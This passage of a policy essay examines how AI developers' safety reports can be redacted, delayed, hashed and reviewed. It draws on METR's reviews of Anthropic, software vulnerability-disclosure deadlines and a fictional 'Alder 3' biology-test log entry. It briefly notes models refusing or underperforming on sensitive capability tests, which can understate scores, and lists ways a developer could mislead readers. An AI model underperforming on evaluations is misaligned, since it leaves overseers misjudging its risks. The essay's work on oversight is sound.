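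The November agreement gave METR the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended significantly on it. METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions, so a reader who distrusts conclusions based on hidden evidence can identify those findings and set them aside. But in the four-company report, the reader had only METR's general assurance about most of what the companies had removed.

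### Anthropic's rules for its own reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, commits the company to publishing risk reports online with some redactions, for example to protect details of its training methods and of organisations it works with. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the updated policy requires the company to disclose when it has made redactions in a public report.

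Anthropic's rules also require it to circulate the full report to at least 200 employees. It did something similar in 2025, when technical staff in general could read the redacted parts of the pilot report. With so many readers inside the company, managers take a risk if they black out a passage for a bad reason, because any of those employees might object. This doesn't inform the public directly, since employees can't publish what they read. Employees also can't catch an omission from the full report unless one of them happens to know about the missing event.

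Anthropic says it aims to have its risk reports reviewed by credible, independent outsiders. It makes a firmer commitment for models that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. It plans to have reports on these models reviewed by at least one party that is expert, "experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". But Anthropic itself judges whether its models have reached that level, and METR's November finding suggests that a reviewer might judge such a level to have been reached earlier than the company does.

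Like the company's management, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review. The trust is a separate body that elects a majority of the company's board. It has had the power to request outside reviews, and to approve the choice of reviewer, since 29 April 2026, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026). The Next Web and thezvi both noted that the trust had not used its power to request a review when the August report appeared.

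The withheld incident would have been a good case for outside review. A reviewer chosen with the trust's approval could have answered one narrow question, whether an abstracted version was possible, and the public would have learned whether Claude was right. METR later reviewed two sections of the report, but it did so by arrangement with Anthropic, and in October it worked under terms that let the company block the result.

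### How independent the reviewer is

METR depends on the companies for the material it reviews. No law gives it a right to see a risk report, so a company that dislikes one review can decline the next. METR acknowledged in the four-company report that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It had set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

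Each of these choices is defensible, and a careful reviewer with no such relationships might have made some of them too, but they all tend to make the report milder. METR's criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its reassurances. Its October 2025 statement that the redactions were reasonable may be true, but it is also what one would expect from a reviewer that hoped to be invited back. Its October 2026 warning about withheld examples is more credible because it went against METR's interest in good relations.

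The companies' power over METR's own text has varied a great deal:

| Review | What the company could do to METR's text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review it before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Redact it or veto it | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about changes in training |
| May 2026, four companies | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information | Some supporting details disappeared |
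| October 2026 | Redact it or veto it | Minor wording and clarifications |
| November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence disappeared |

The published reviews are little evidence that Anthropic never used its veto, because the public might never have heard of a vetoed review. In March the company reduced this risk by allowing METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if it never appeared. METR said then that it wanted to move towards agreements that allowed redactions but no veto. Jurkovic and colleagues still worked under a veto in October because their agreement predated new terms that Anthropic had announced for independent evaluators. They expected later reviews to be different.

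Removing the veto was an improvement, even though the November review had far more redactions than any before it. A company that can only redact has to leave a visible gap, which a veto does not, and METR can tell readers how much its conclusions depend on the redacted material. Similarly, `?.example.com` was preferable to an unlogged certificate because the owner could at least see from the question mark that something existed.

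Confidentiality also limits who can check the reviewer's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This secrecy protects companies from leaks and probably makes them willing to share more, but it also leaves few colleagues to catch a mistake in a sensitive review. During the 2025 review, only a small team could read the material at first, though METR later got permission to consult the rest of its core staff.

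Money is less of a concern, because METR is funded by donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't mitigate. AI companies do give it access to their models and let it use them for free, which it needs for its research as well as its reviews. This is a smaller conflict than that of an ordinary auditor, who is paid by the client, but a company could still make METR's other work harder by withdrawing its cooperation.

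A reviewer also needs employees who feel free to talk. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. OpenAI said the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed that account, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Whoever is right, employees at other companies may now hesitate when a reviewer asks to interview them. Written permission from their company, naming the reviewer and the topics, would make it easier to agree.

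A regulator would not have most of these problems. The EU's AI Office receives full reports from companies that sign its code of practice, and a company can't silently withdraw after seeing a draft opinion. But the AI Office does not have to tell the public whether a redaction matters, which METR has done well. A law could give an approved reviewer both a right to the full text and a duty to publish a statement on every redaction. The company could ask the reviewer to remove a dangerous detail from the statement, but could not block the statement itself.

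METR often reviewed a draft, and in March it expected the final report to match what it had read "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording". Readers cannot confirm that METR's opinion applies to the redacted text. Even without a law, this would be easy to fix. The developer could publish a salted hash of the full final report, and the reviewer could check its own copy against that hash and print the same value in the review.

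## Publishing details after a delay

An outside reviewer can tell the public whether hidden text matters, but readers still can't judge the text for themselves. If the reason for hiding it is temporary, the developer can promise to publish it later. Security researchers have handled software flaws this way for years. They report a flaw privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) and publish the details after a deadline.

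Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains why it chose a 90-day deadline. For more than a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025, the team had handled 2,131 flaws under the deadline and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and vendors might have sped up anyway, but the contrast with the earlier decade suggests that the deadline helped.

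### What starts and stops the clock

Project Zero counts days from when it sends its report to the vendor. Until November 2026, a patch could change the publication date. If the vendor released one within 90 days, the team waited another 30 days so that users could install it. A flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and one patched on day 90 became public on day 120. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published that day, unless the vendor had promised a fix within the next 14 days.

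*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced these rules on 13 November with a single deadline, under which Project Zero publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it, patched or not. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Silvanovich gave two main reasons for dropping the extra 30-day wait after a patch. Attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the wait protected few people. The team was also finding several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one was really fixed.

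For now, the simpler rule keeps the details of a flaw patched on day 47 hidden until day 90, 13 days longer than before. Project Zero accepted this delay to avoid arguments over the publication date.

Project Zero is shortening the period in stages because vendors warned against cutting it all at once. They said they might rush to fix flaws that Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones from other researchers, or decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying.

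A few exceptions remain. The team publishes after seven days if attackers are already using a flaw, and sooner than planned if the vendor asks or somebody else has published the details. It can also allow more time when early publication would cause widespread harm. According to Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it has done so five times in 12 years, all publicly recorded. In one case, the team kept Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors, private for 216 days.

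### Announcing a flaw before describing it

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it. Willis (2025) introduced the practice as a trial. Each notice gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. One entry lists a flaw in Apple's image codecs, the software that opens pictures, which the team reported on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

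Willis mainly wanted to help companies that build on other companies' software. For example, a phone maker that uses a chip supplier's code can ask the supplier for the fix once it knows one is due.

The notices also let outsiders see who is late. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page listed 44 open reports and six more that had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of the six concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. One of the Pixel flaws had gone unfixed for 231 days, a delay that readers can understand without knowing anything about software and that Google can't easily deny.

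Willis argued that a notice would not help attackers, since everybody knows that complex software has flaws. This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Of the 44 open reports, 25 concerned Apple's image codecs, and an attacker with a capable AI model could take this as a hint about where to search. But image software is a familiar target, so many attackers would probably have searched there anyway.

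### Reading an entry in Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic's ledger of software flaws found by its Claude models is the closest existing example of a delayed-release log run by an AI developer. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and knew of patches for 629. Each entry contains a SHA-3-512 hash of a document about one flaw, and shows more as time passes:

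1. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, readers see only the hash and the date of the commitment.
2. Once it has sent the report, readers also see the entry's status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure window closes, readers see an identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with a link to a page about it.

At the second stage the ledger marks the entry "disclosed", which means only that the maintainer knows. The entry still hides the product's name, whereas Project Zero announces the names of affected products within a week. But Project Zero's notices contain no hash, so readers can't check whether the team later changed its report.

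A reader can verify a revealed entry by checking it against its hash. For example, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* covers a flaw in Craft CMS, a program for managing websites, that let anyone with a shared preview link log in as the administrator. It includes a download of the document that was hashed. The reader runs the file through SHA-3-512 and checks that the result matches the value in the ledger, which begins dc75439e. The document contains no salt, but it is too long to guess.

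The check is useful even for small changes. The flaw is listed as a "privilege-escalation" in the document and an "auth-bypass" in the November ledger. Anthropic explains that category names can change between updates. The hashed document preserves the original label, so readers can see that the account of the flaw is unchanged apart from its category.

As with the Botan flaw, the hash proves little about timing. According to Anthropic, the patch came out on 18 February, and the company committed to the document on 8 May and revealed it on 20 May, two days before the ledger appeared.

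### How the ledger handles mistakes

Anthropic marks entries it has edited. It also marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding or learns that the flaw was already known. If two entries turn out to describe the same flaw, Anthropic publishes the details under only one and marks the other as a duplicate. If it notices the duplication after revealing the duplicate entry, that entry stays readable and links to the other where possible. If it notices earlier, readers see only the duplicate's hash and date, and can't find the other entry to check the claim of duplication.

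These rules are adequate for software flaws, since Anthropic has little to gain from hiding one. They would be too loose for a safety log, where a developer could hide an unfavorable test result by calling it a duplicate before its details are due to be published.

Anthropic can also clear a reveal after publication. It takes down the report and the hashed document but leaves the hash and identifiers in the ledger. Readers who saved the document can still verify it against the hash, but everyone else has to trust them or Anthropic. Anthropic may have a good reason to clear a reveal, such as a report that went out before users had a patch, but the ledger's rules don't list the permitted grounds.

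The company does publish some unflattering corrections. Three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported, were lower in November than in October, because it had found many duplicates and stopped counting them. It explained this on the ledger's information page.

Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash. Anyone can test this by saving the full ledger and comparing it with a later version, and the company publishes a checksum of the data with each snapshot. If a hash disappeared, someone with an old copy of the ledger that contained it would have to convince people that the copy was genuine. A certificate log offers stronger protection because its operator signs each root.

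### Missed deadlines

Anthropic's summary figures don't include the number of revealed entries. The ledger's lists of public security advisories cover 98 different findings, and Anthropic lists an advisory only after the disclosure window has closed. So at least 98 entries, or about 1.3% of the ledger, were public in early November. The number could be higher, because some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

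Outsiders had already asked whether the company would keep to its schedule. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted 27 revealed findings in June, unchanged since the launch nearly three weeks earlier. Another ten had passed the 90-day deadline without being revealed, and 168 more would reach it within a month. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data about software flaws, but the count came from a public ledger, so others could repeat it.

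If Anthropic had revealed all of those flaws on time, at least 205 would have been public by mid-July. Four months later, the advisory lists still included only 98. This gap doesn't prove the company missed most of its deadlines, because it may have revealed some flaws that had no advisory, withdrawn others or granted extensions.

In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still undisclosed after the deadline. The company gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days and promised to start publishing the reports on 1 January 2027. It did not say how many flaws were overdue. Readers can't count them reliably because hidden entries omit the report date and the deadline, both of which Project Zero's notices include.

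Anthropic has addressed one of Garrity's other complaints. In June the ledger left out a serious flaw in FreeBSD, the only flaw in the company's original announcement with a public identifier. The ledger now includes it. But a flaw in the publishing program Ghost has a different Anthropic identifier from the one Garrity recorded. The company may have marked the earlier entry as a duplicate or withdrawn it, which its rules allow.

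### Schneier's criticism and the backlog

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, posted on his blog Schneier on Security on 8 June 2026, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier observed that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and wrote that there was "something fishy about the data". He considered it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws. It explained that the number was low because most reports were still early in the 90-day window, some maintainers had probably released fixes without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

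The November figures allow a partial test of this. In May Anthropic counted 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws of all severities, or 6%. By November it counted 629 patches for 5,087 flaws, or 12%. The share doubled, as expected if time was part of the problem. But all the reports counted in May were more than 90 days old by late August, so the newness of the reports can no longer explain most of the gap between flaws reported and flaws patched.

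Overload is a plausible explanation for the rest. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, far more than they had patched. Schneier's suspicion that something is wrong with the findings is harder to settle. Security firms hired by Anthropic confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but the company sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without that independent check, and warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers may be ignoring some reports because the findings are wrong or trivial. Hashes can't resolve Schneier's doubts, which were about the quality of the hidden reports rather than their dates.

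Anthropic's deadline starts only when it sends a report, and in May it had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Those flaws could go unreported indefinitely without becoming overdue.

### Which deadline applies now

Anthropic's current policy page, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, lists shorter deadlines for flaws that the company reports from 1 January 2027. The 90-day rule applies to flaws it reports before then. A critical flaw reported on 31 December 2026 has a deadline of 31 March, while one reported the next day has a deadline of 31 January.

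| Policy | If there is no patch | If there is a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Publishes on day 90 | Publishes 30 days after the patch |
| Project Zero now | Publishes on day 90 | Publishes on day 90 |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | Publishes on day 90 | Gives full details about 45 days after the patch |
| Anthropic, reports sent from 2027 | Publishes on day 30 for serious flaws and day 45 for others | Gives full details about 30 days after the patch |

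Anthropic shortened its deadlines because different AI models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for three months. Its exceptions are much broader than Project Zero's. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. Anthropic can also adjust a deadline in "extenuating circumstances" and will negotiate a schedule for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power stations.

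The length of the new deadline depends on how serious the flaw is, and Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating of its severity. A maintainer who rates a flaw as medium instead of high gains 15 days. Silvanovich rejected severity as a basis for deadlines because attackers are just as likely to find a minor flaw as a major one.

Garrity found the old policy contradictory. It promised to share details after 90 days or when a patch came out, whichever was sooner, but also to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. The new version makes the same two promises with shorter periods. They are compatible if Anthropic intends to publish a brief notice first and the full report later, though the policy doesn't state this.

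A larger gap is that the new deadlines don't cover flaws that no person has reviewed, as Zorz (2026) notes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Zorz adds that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to those flaws. If Anthropic counts the reports it sends straight to maintainers as unreviewed, more than half of its reports could have no stated deadline.

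### When a delay suits a safety record

Software disclosure works partly because the researcher who finds a flaw is usually independent of the vendor. Project Zero can publish a flaw in Apple's software without Apple's consent. When an AI developer runs its own safety test, it both finds the problem and is responsible for it, and it may hold the only copy of the report. In that case, nobody else can publish the report if the developer lets the deadline pass.

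Anthropic's record with the ledger shows that a company can fall behind on publishing reports even when the overdue ones are mostly about other people's mistakes. Anthropic had a decent reason for the delay, since publication could have exposed users to attack. A developer would have less defensible reasons to delay a report about its own failed test.

Delay also works only if the information becomes safer to publish or less valuable with time. A method of bypassing a model's safeguards is the nearest equivalent to a software flaw. The developer can block the method, confirm that it no longer works and then describe it. Describing it is less safe when the same method works on other companies' models, and much less safe when people have already downloaded the model, because the developer can't update those copies.

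Trade secrets lose their value more gradually. A training technique that gives a developer an advantage today may no longer do so in two years, because rivals have discovered it or something better has replaced it. A developer could commit to publishing after a set date. That date should fall within five years, because California and New York don't require developers to keep the unredacted text for longer. If the date is later, somebody else should hold a copy.

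The log shouldn't set a publication date for a laboratory protocol for a dangerous pathogen. New vaccines or better screening of DNA orders might make the protocol less dangerous, but nobody can predict when. The log can still set a date for other parts of the same record, such as the developer's explanation of why it chose a particular test.

Even when a delay is justified, it also makes a report less useful to readers. Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 came out in October 2025. If the company had held it back for a year, it would have appeared after the reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, too late to help anyone decide whether to rely on Opus 4. People can still use a report published after a long delay to check whether a developer was honest, but not to make decisions about a current model.

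Early notices like Project Zero's would reduce this drawback. Within a week of a safety incident, a developer could announce that it had occurred, name the model and say when it would publish the details. The public would then know when to start asking questions. By contrast, California will combine incidents in anonymized annual reports, so readers won't be able to match an incident to a particular model.

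### Fixed dates and events

A fixed date is the easiest rule to enforce, since a program can list every overdue entry. But the date may arrive while the information is still dangerous. Project Zero accepts this risk because a deadline makes vendors fix flaws faster and because attackers may find the flaws anyway. Neither reason applies to a trade secret, which doesn't need fixing. So its date should be a cautious estimate of when the secret will lose its value.

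Tying publication to an event can match the danger more closely than a fixed delay. The developer might promise to publish when it has fixed a safeguard, retired a model or finished an investigation. Somebody then has to decide whether the event has happened, and Project Zero stopped making that decision after repeated arguments with vendors about what counted as a fix. The problem is worse when the developer controls the event, since it could put off publication by keeping an old model running for a single customer.

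Setting both an event and a fixed date is better than using an event alone. The developer could promise to publish an incident report 30 days after its investigation ends or on 1 June, whichever comes first. If it needs longer, it should have to log the new date and the reason before the old date passes. Readers could then count the extensions and would be more tolerant of one than of five.

### Release by a third party

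Neither kind of promise helps if the developer refuses to publish. To guard against this, the developer could give the document to a third party on the day it logs the hash. The third party would check the document against the hash and publish it on the agreed date. The third party could also decide on requests for more time, so that the developer, which benefits from delay, would not make that decision.

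Software security already has intermediaries, though they mostly coordinate repairs. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator, after 30 days under its old policy and 15 under its new one. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites on 25 June to handle security incidents for critical open-source projects. An AI safety log would need a holder with more authority, enough to publish over the developer's objection.

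The main drawback is an extra copy that somebody could steal or leak. Project Zero usually refuses to share its reports with third parties before publication, partly because it has seen leaks. A developer could lower the risk by encrypting the document and splitting the key among five organisations, so that any three together could decrypt it. One careless organisation would then reveal nothing, and the document would still be readable if two organisations disappeared.

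A holder that depends on the company's cooperation, as METR does, could also face pressure not to publish. A regulator or a court would be harder to influence but would probably move slowly. The contract should therefore make publication automatic unless the holder finds a specific danger, which it would have to describe publicly in general terms.

### Time-locked encryption

Time-locked encryption is meant to remove the need for anyone to publish a document at the right moment. The developer publishes it immediately, but encrypted so that nobody can read it until later.

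Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described one way to do this in 1996. The key is the answer to a calculation that must be done one step at a time, so a thousand computers can't finish it much faster than one. The solver starts with 2 and squares it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a public number. If that number is 77 and there are ten steps, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, and the final 16 is the key.

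The author needs a shortcut to prepare the puzzle. Ten squarings turn 2 into 2^1024. Because the author knows that 77 is 7 × 11, they can divide 1024 by 6 × 10 and use only the remainder, 4, as the exponent. This gives the answer, 2^4 or 16, without the ten squarings. A real puzzle uses vastly more squarings and replaces 77 with a number hundreds of digits long, which outsiders can't feasibly factor.

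The person who sets a time-lock puzzle chooses the number of steps needed to solve it but can't know how fast future computers will perform them. In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle designed to take about 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after roughly three and a half years of computing. Somebody also has to want the answer enough to keep a computer running until the puzzle is solved, which is doubtful for a routine safety report.

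A newer method ties the release to a date. A network called drand, whose members include Cloudflare, publishes a new digital signature every few seconds. Software can encrypt a document today so that the signature for a chosen moment next year will unlock it. This works only if the network is still running then and any members who collude are too few to produce the signature early.

With either method, the developer might encrypt a worthless file, and readers would find out only when it was decrypted. An outside reviewer could prevent this by reading the document and checking that it matches the encrypted version. A harder problem is that nobody can extend the deadline, so if a developer time-locks the description of a flaw and the patch is late, the description becomes readable anyway. The encrypted file is also public from the first day, so a future weakness in the encryption would expose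 the document early, whereas a salted hash doesn't contain the document.

This makes time-locking a reasonable choice for thresholds, staff forecasts and minor trade secrets, where an early leak would do limited harm and a developer might later regret promising to publish. It is a bad choice for a pathogen protocol, which could be given a review date instead of a release date. A qualified outsider could read the protocol every two years, for example, decide whether it was still dangerous and log the decision.

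## One AI safety log entry, field by field

A single log entry can need several of these treatments, because one safety test can involve a harmless date, dangerous questions and a commercially sensitive method. In the fictional example below, a developer called Alder tests whether its model, Alder 3, could help somebody make a biological weapon. The model reaches the company's threshold, and Alder releases it with extra safeguards.

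Real companies have made similar decisions. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on two long virology tasks, treating any score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic concluded that the model might significantly help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and released it with filters, restricted access and other safeguards. OpenAI (2026) released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its own policy.

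### The entry on the day Alder logs it

Alder submits the entry to an independent log operator a week before the release. Alder hashes each hidden text with a different salt, so it can reveal one without revealing the others.

| Field | What readers see on 1 March 2027 | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 58 | Public |
| Date | 1 March 2027, set by the log operator | Public |
| Model | Alder 3, with a hash of its weights | Public |
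| Policy clause | Bio-1: significant help to people with basic training in making a known biological weapon | Public |
| Threshold | 80% of tasks, as planned in entry 51 | Public |
| Score | 84% | Public |
| Sample size | 50 tasks, of which the model completed 42 | Public |
| Test content | A hash beginning 9c41 | Hash only |
| Method | Planning tasks; refusals off; best of ten attempts; two hours per attempt | Summary, with a hash of the full text |
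| Decision: outcome | Release on 8 March with a filter on biology requests | Public |
| Decision: reasons | A hash beginning 2e7b; publication due on 1 March 2029 | Delayed |
| Person responsible | R. Marsh, chief risk officer | Public |
| Reason for each omission | Test content: public safety (laboratory steps). Method: trade secret (prompts and tools). Reasons: public safety (weaknesses of the filter) | Public |

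The entry number, date, model and policy clause are public because hiding them would protect almost nothing. Alder is about to announce the model anyway. The threshold is public for the same reason. Alder registered it in entry 51 before the test, so readers can see that the company didn't raise it afterwards.

Somebody looking for a dangerous model could learn from the score that Alder 3 is worth trying. They could infer nearly as much from the release announcement, since a company has little reason to put a biology filter on a model with no knowledge of biology.

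Readers need the sample size to interpret the score. With 50 tasks, a score of 84% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the model's real success rate could be below the threshold. Readers also need the number of human judges. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. An average of those ratings would mislead anyone who didn't know there were only three.

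Alder publishes only a hash of the test content because the questions and answers include laboratory steps that will still be dangerous in ten years.

The method field contains a summary because outsiders can learn a lot about a test from a few settings that are harmless to disclose. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's published evidence, examined a test in which the model and human participants designed RNA sequences. Anthropic had disclosed that the model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), while the humans got two to three hours. The reviewers estimated that the humans had between two and ten times the model's resources, and suspected that the test had understated the model's ability. They could raise this objection without seeing any prompts, though they added that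 they couldn't be certain without more information.

The outcome of Alder's decision and the reasons for it need different treatment. Everybody will see that Alder released the model, so the outcome is public. The memo with the reasons describes requests that got past the filter, so it should become safer to publish once Alder has replaced the filter. Two years is a guess at how long the replacement will take, and it is well within the five-year retention period in California and New York.

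A release entry can't show whether the promised safeguards stay on. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. If something similar happened at Alder, the company would have to log an incident that referred to entry 58.

The name of the person responsible is public because somebody has to answer questions about the decision. Anthropic's policy gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on its risk reports, and lists personal privacy as a ground for redaction. Privacy is a weak reason to hide the name of a senior officer who approves releases, but a much better reason to leave out the names of the staff who ran the test, because people who want the laboratory steps might approach or threaten them.

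The reason for each omission must be public so that readers can tell whether material was withheld as hazardous or as confidential. Anthropic's policy lists four grounds for redaction (legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy), but its reasons "include but are not limited to" these. Anthropic also warns that the published justification will often be very high-level. Alder's log requires both a ground from a fixed list and the kind of material withheld. These labels can still be wrong, and METR found that one of Anthropic's was.

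### After the review and after the delay

Alder can't edit entry 58, so an outside reviewer adds a new entry that refers to it. Anthropic's policy asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, and Alder uses the same period. Entry 64, dated 31 March 2027, records four findings:

- The full texts match the hashes in entry 58.
- The transcripts support the score of 42 out of 50.
- The model refused three of the eight tasks it failed, which the summary of the method left out.
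- Withholding the test content was justified, but the withheld reasons affect how far readers should trust the filter.

The third finding means the score may understate what the model can do. If the model had completed the three tasks it refused, it would have scored 90%. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Mythos 5.1. Even a version without the usual safeguards occasionally refused or underperformed on sensitive biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this had no significant effect on its conclusions. In Alder's case the refusals don't change the decision either, since the model had already reached the threshold, but they could have changed it if the model had scored 76%.

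The review appears three weeks after the public started using Alder 3. Alder could have waited for the review before releasing the model. An earlier review would have been more useful, but the pending release would also have given the reviewer a reason to hurry.

On 1 March 2029 Alder publishes the decision memo and its salt as entry 190. A reader who hashes them together gets the value beginning 2e7b. The memo shows that the filter missed 9 of 300 disguised requests in testing, and that one of three managers wanted to postpone the release. Readers can now judge whether the decision was reasonable, although few people may still be using Alder 3. The test content stays hidden, and the log lists a date on which a qualified outsider will look at it again.

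### Five dishonest moves

Suppose instead that Alder wants to mislead its readers. The easiest way is to leave the event out of the log. None of the four treatments can expose this, because they apply only to entries that exist. But the release is public, so if the log's rules require a biology entry for every new model, anyone can notice on 8 March that Alder 3 doesn't have one. The rule wouldn't cover a model that only Alder's staff used. It also wouldn't stop Alder from discarding the test with the score of 84% and logging an easier one. Only employees or a reviewer with access to the company's computing records could discover that substitution.

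A total can help outsiders ask about omissions. The office of US Rep. Casar published a follow-up letter to Anthropic about three security incidents. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the letter asked which period, models and types of evaluation they covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Alder could be required to log a similar total, such as the number of biology tests it ran on each model.

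Altering a public score is much harder. If Alder changed 42 to 38, which would put the model below the threshold, anyone with an older signed root could prove it. A change to the hidden test content would go undetected until someone with access to the text checked it against the hash.

Honest developers sometimes have to correct scores too. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic didn't consider the differences meaningful. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests after releasing GPT-6 Astra and recorded the change in a dated list in the model's system card. In Anthropic's ledger of software flaws, a revised severity rating appears next to the one in the hashed document. Alder's log should likewise show both scores and the reason for the change.

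An append-only log doesn't help if Alder enters a false score on the first day, but a reviewer with the transcripts could catch it. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, which gives employees a specific violation to report (AGORA's unofficial copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Alder could also log two versions, one with a passing result and one with a failing one, and reveal whichever it preferred. Readers will see the contradiction if the scores are public. If the scores are hidden, readers will still see from the numbering that one test has two hashes.

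A subtler trick, which would need the log operator's help, is to show one version to the regulator and another to the public. The usual remedy is gossip, in which users compare what the log has shown them. But Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Think Global, Act Local*, found the few existing gossip protocols unsuited to near-term deployment and objected that they depend on auditors whom users must trust blindly. The problem is easier to solve for an AI safety log, which might receive a few hundred entries a year. The reviewer could print the log's current root in every review, and each reader could compare it with their own copy.

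The fourth move is to redact the decisive passage. If Alder had left refusals on during the test and cut that fact from the method summary, readers would see a reassuring score and a plausible list of settings. A reviewer could expose the omission within a month, but if the field were only delayed, readers would learn of it when the text came out.

Anthropic's policy calls a report "significantly redacted" if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with the conclusions. Such redactions require an outside review only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, so a decisive gap in the biology section wouldn't require one by itself. The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked third parties to examine the model's chemical and biological capabilities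 before release, although it had done so for other risks.

Missing the reveal date is the easiest move to detect, because anyone can read the date in entry 58 and look for the memo on 2 March 2029. VulnCheck counted Anthropic's overdue software reports the same way. If Alder missed the date, readers would know it had broken its promise, but they would get the memo only if someone else had a copy and was allowed to publish it.

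| Move | Treatment that exposes it | Who can tell | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the event out | None | Anyone, if every release needs an entry; otherwise mainly staff | On the day of release |
| Alter the score later | Public | Anyone with an older signed root | As soon as they compare |
| Alter hidden text later | Hash only | A reviewer or regulator with the text | When they check the hash |
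| Log two results for one test | Public or hash only | Anyone who reads the log | When the second appears |
| Show readers different logs | Public | Readers who compare signed roots | When they compare |
| Redact the decisive passage | Summary, with a review | The reviewer, who tells the public | Within about 30 days |
| Redact the decisive passage | Delayed | Anyone | When the text comes out |
| Miss the reveal date | Delayed | Anyone | The next day |

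No single treatment works for every field in the table. Public fields protect the score best, but readers must rely on the reviewer to learn whether the score was true to begin with.

### Four conditions that made refusing redaction workable

Google could refuse redacted certificates partly because of four favourable conditions, and AI records meet them only in part.

A domain owner could check a certificate entry from the name alone, because the owner of example.com knew whether it had asked for a certificate for www. Sometimes even a stranger could see that an entry looked wrong. Nobody outside Alder can tell from the words "Alder 3, 42 of 50" whether the model completed 42 tasks. The domain owner who checks a certificate is also a separate organisation from the CA that issues it, with its own interests, whereas Alder builds the model, runs the test and writes the entry.

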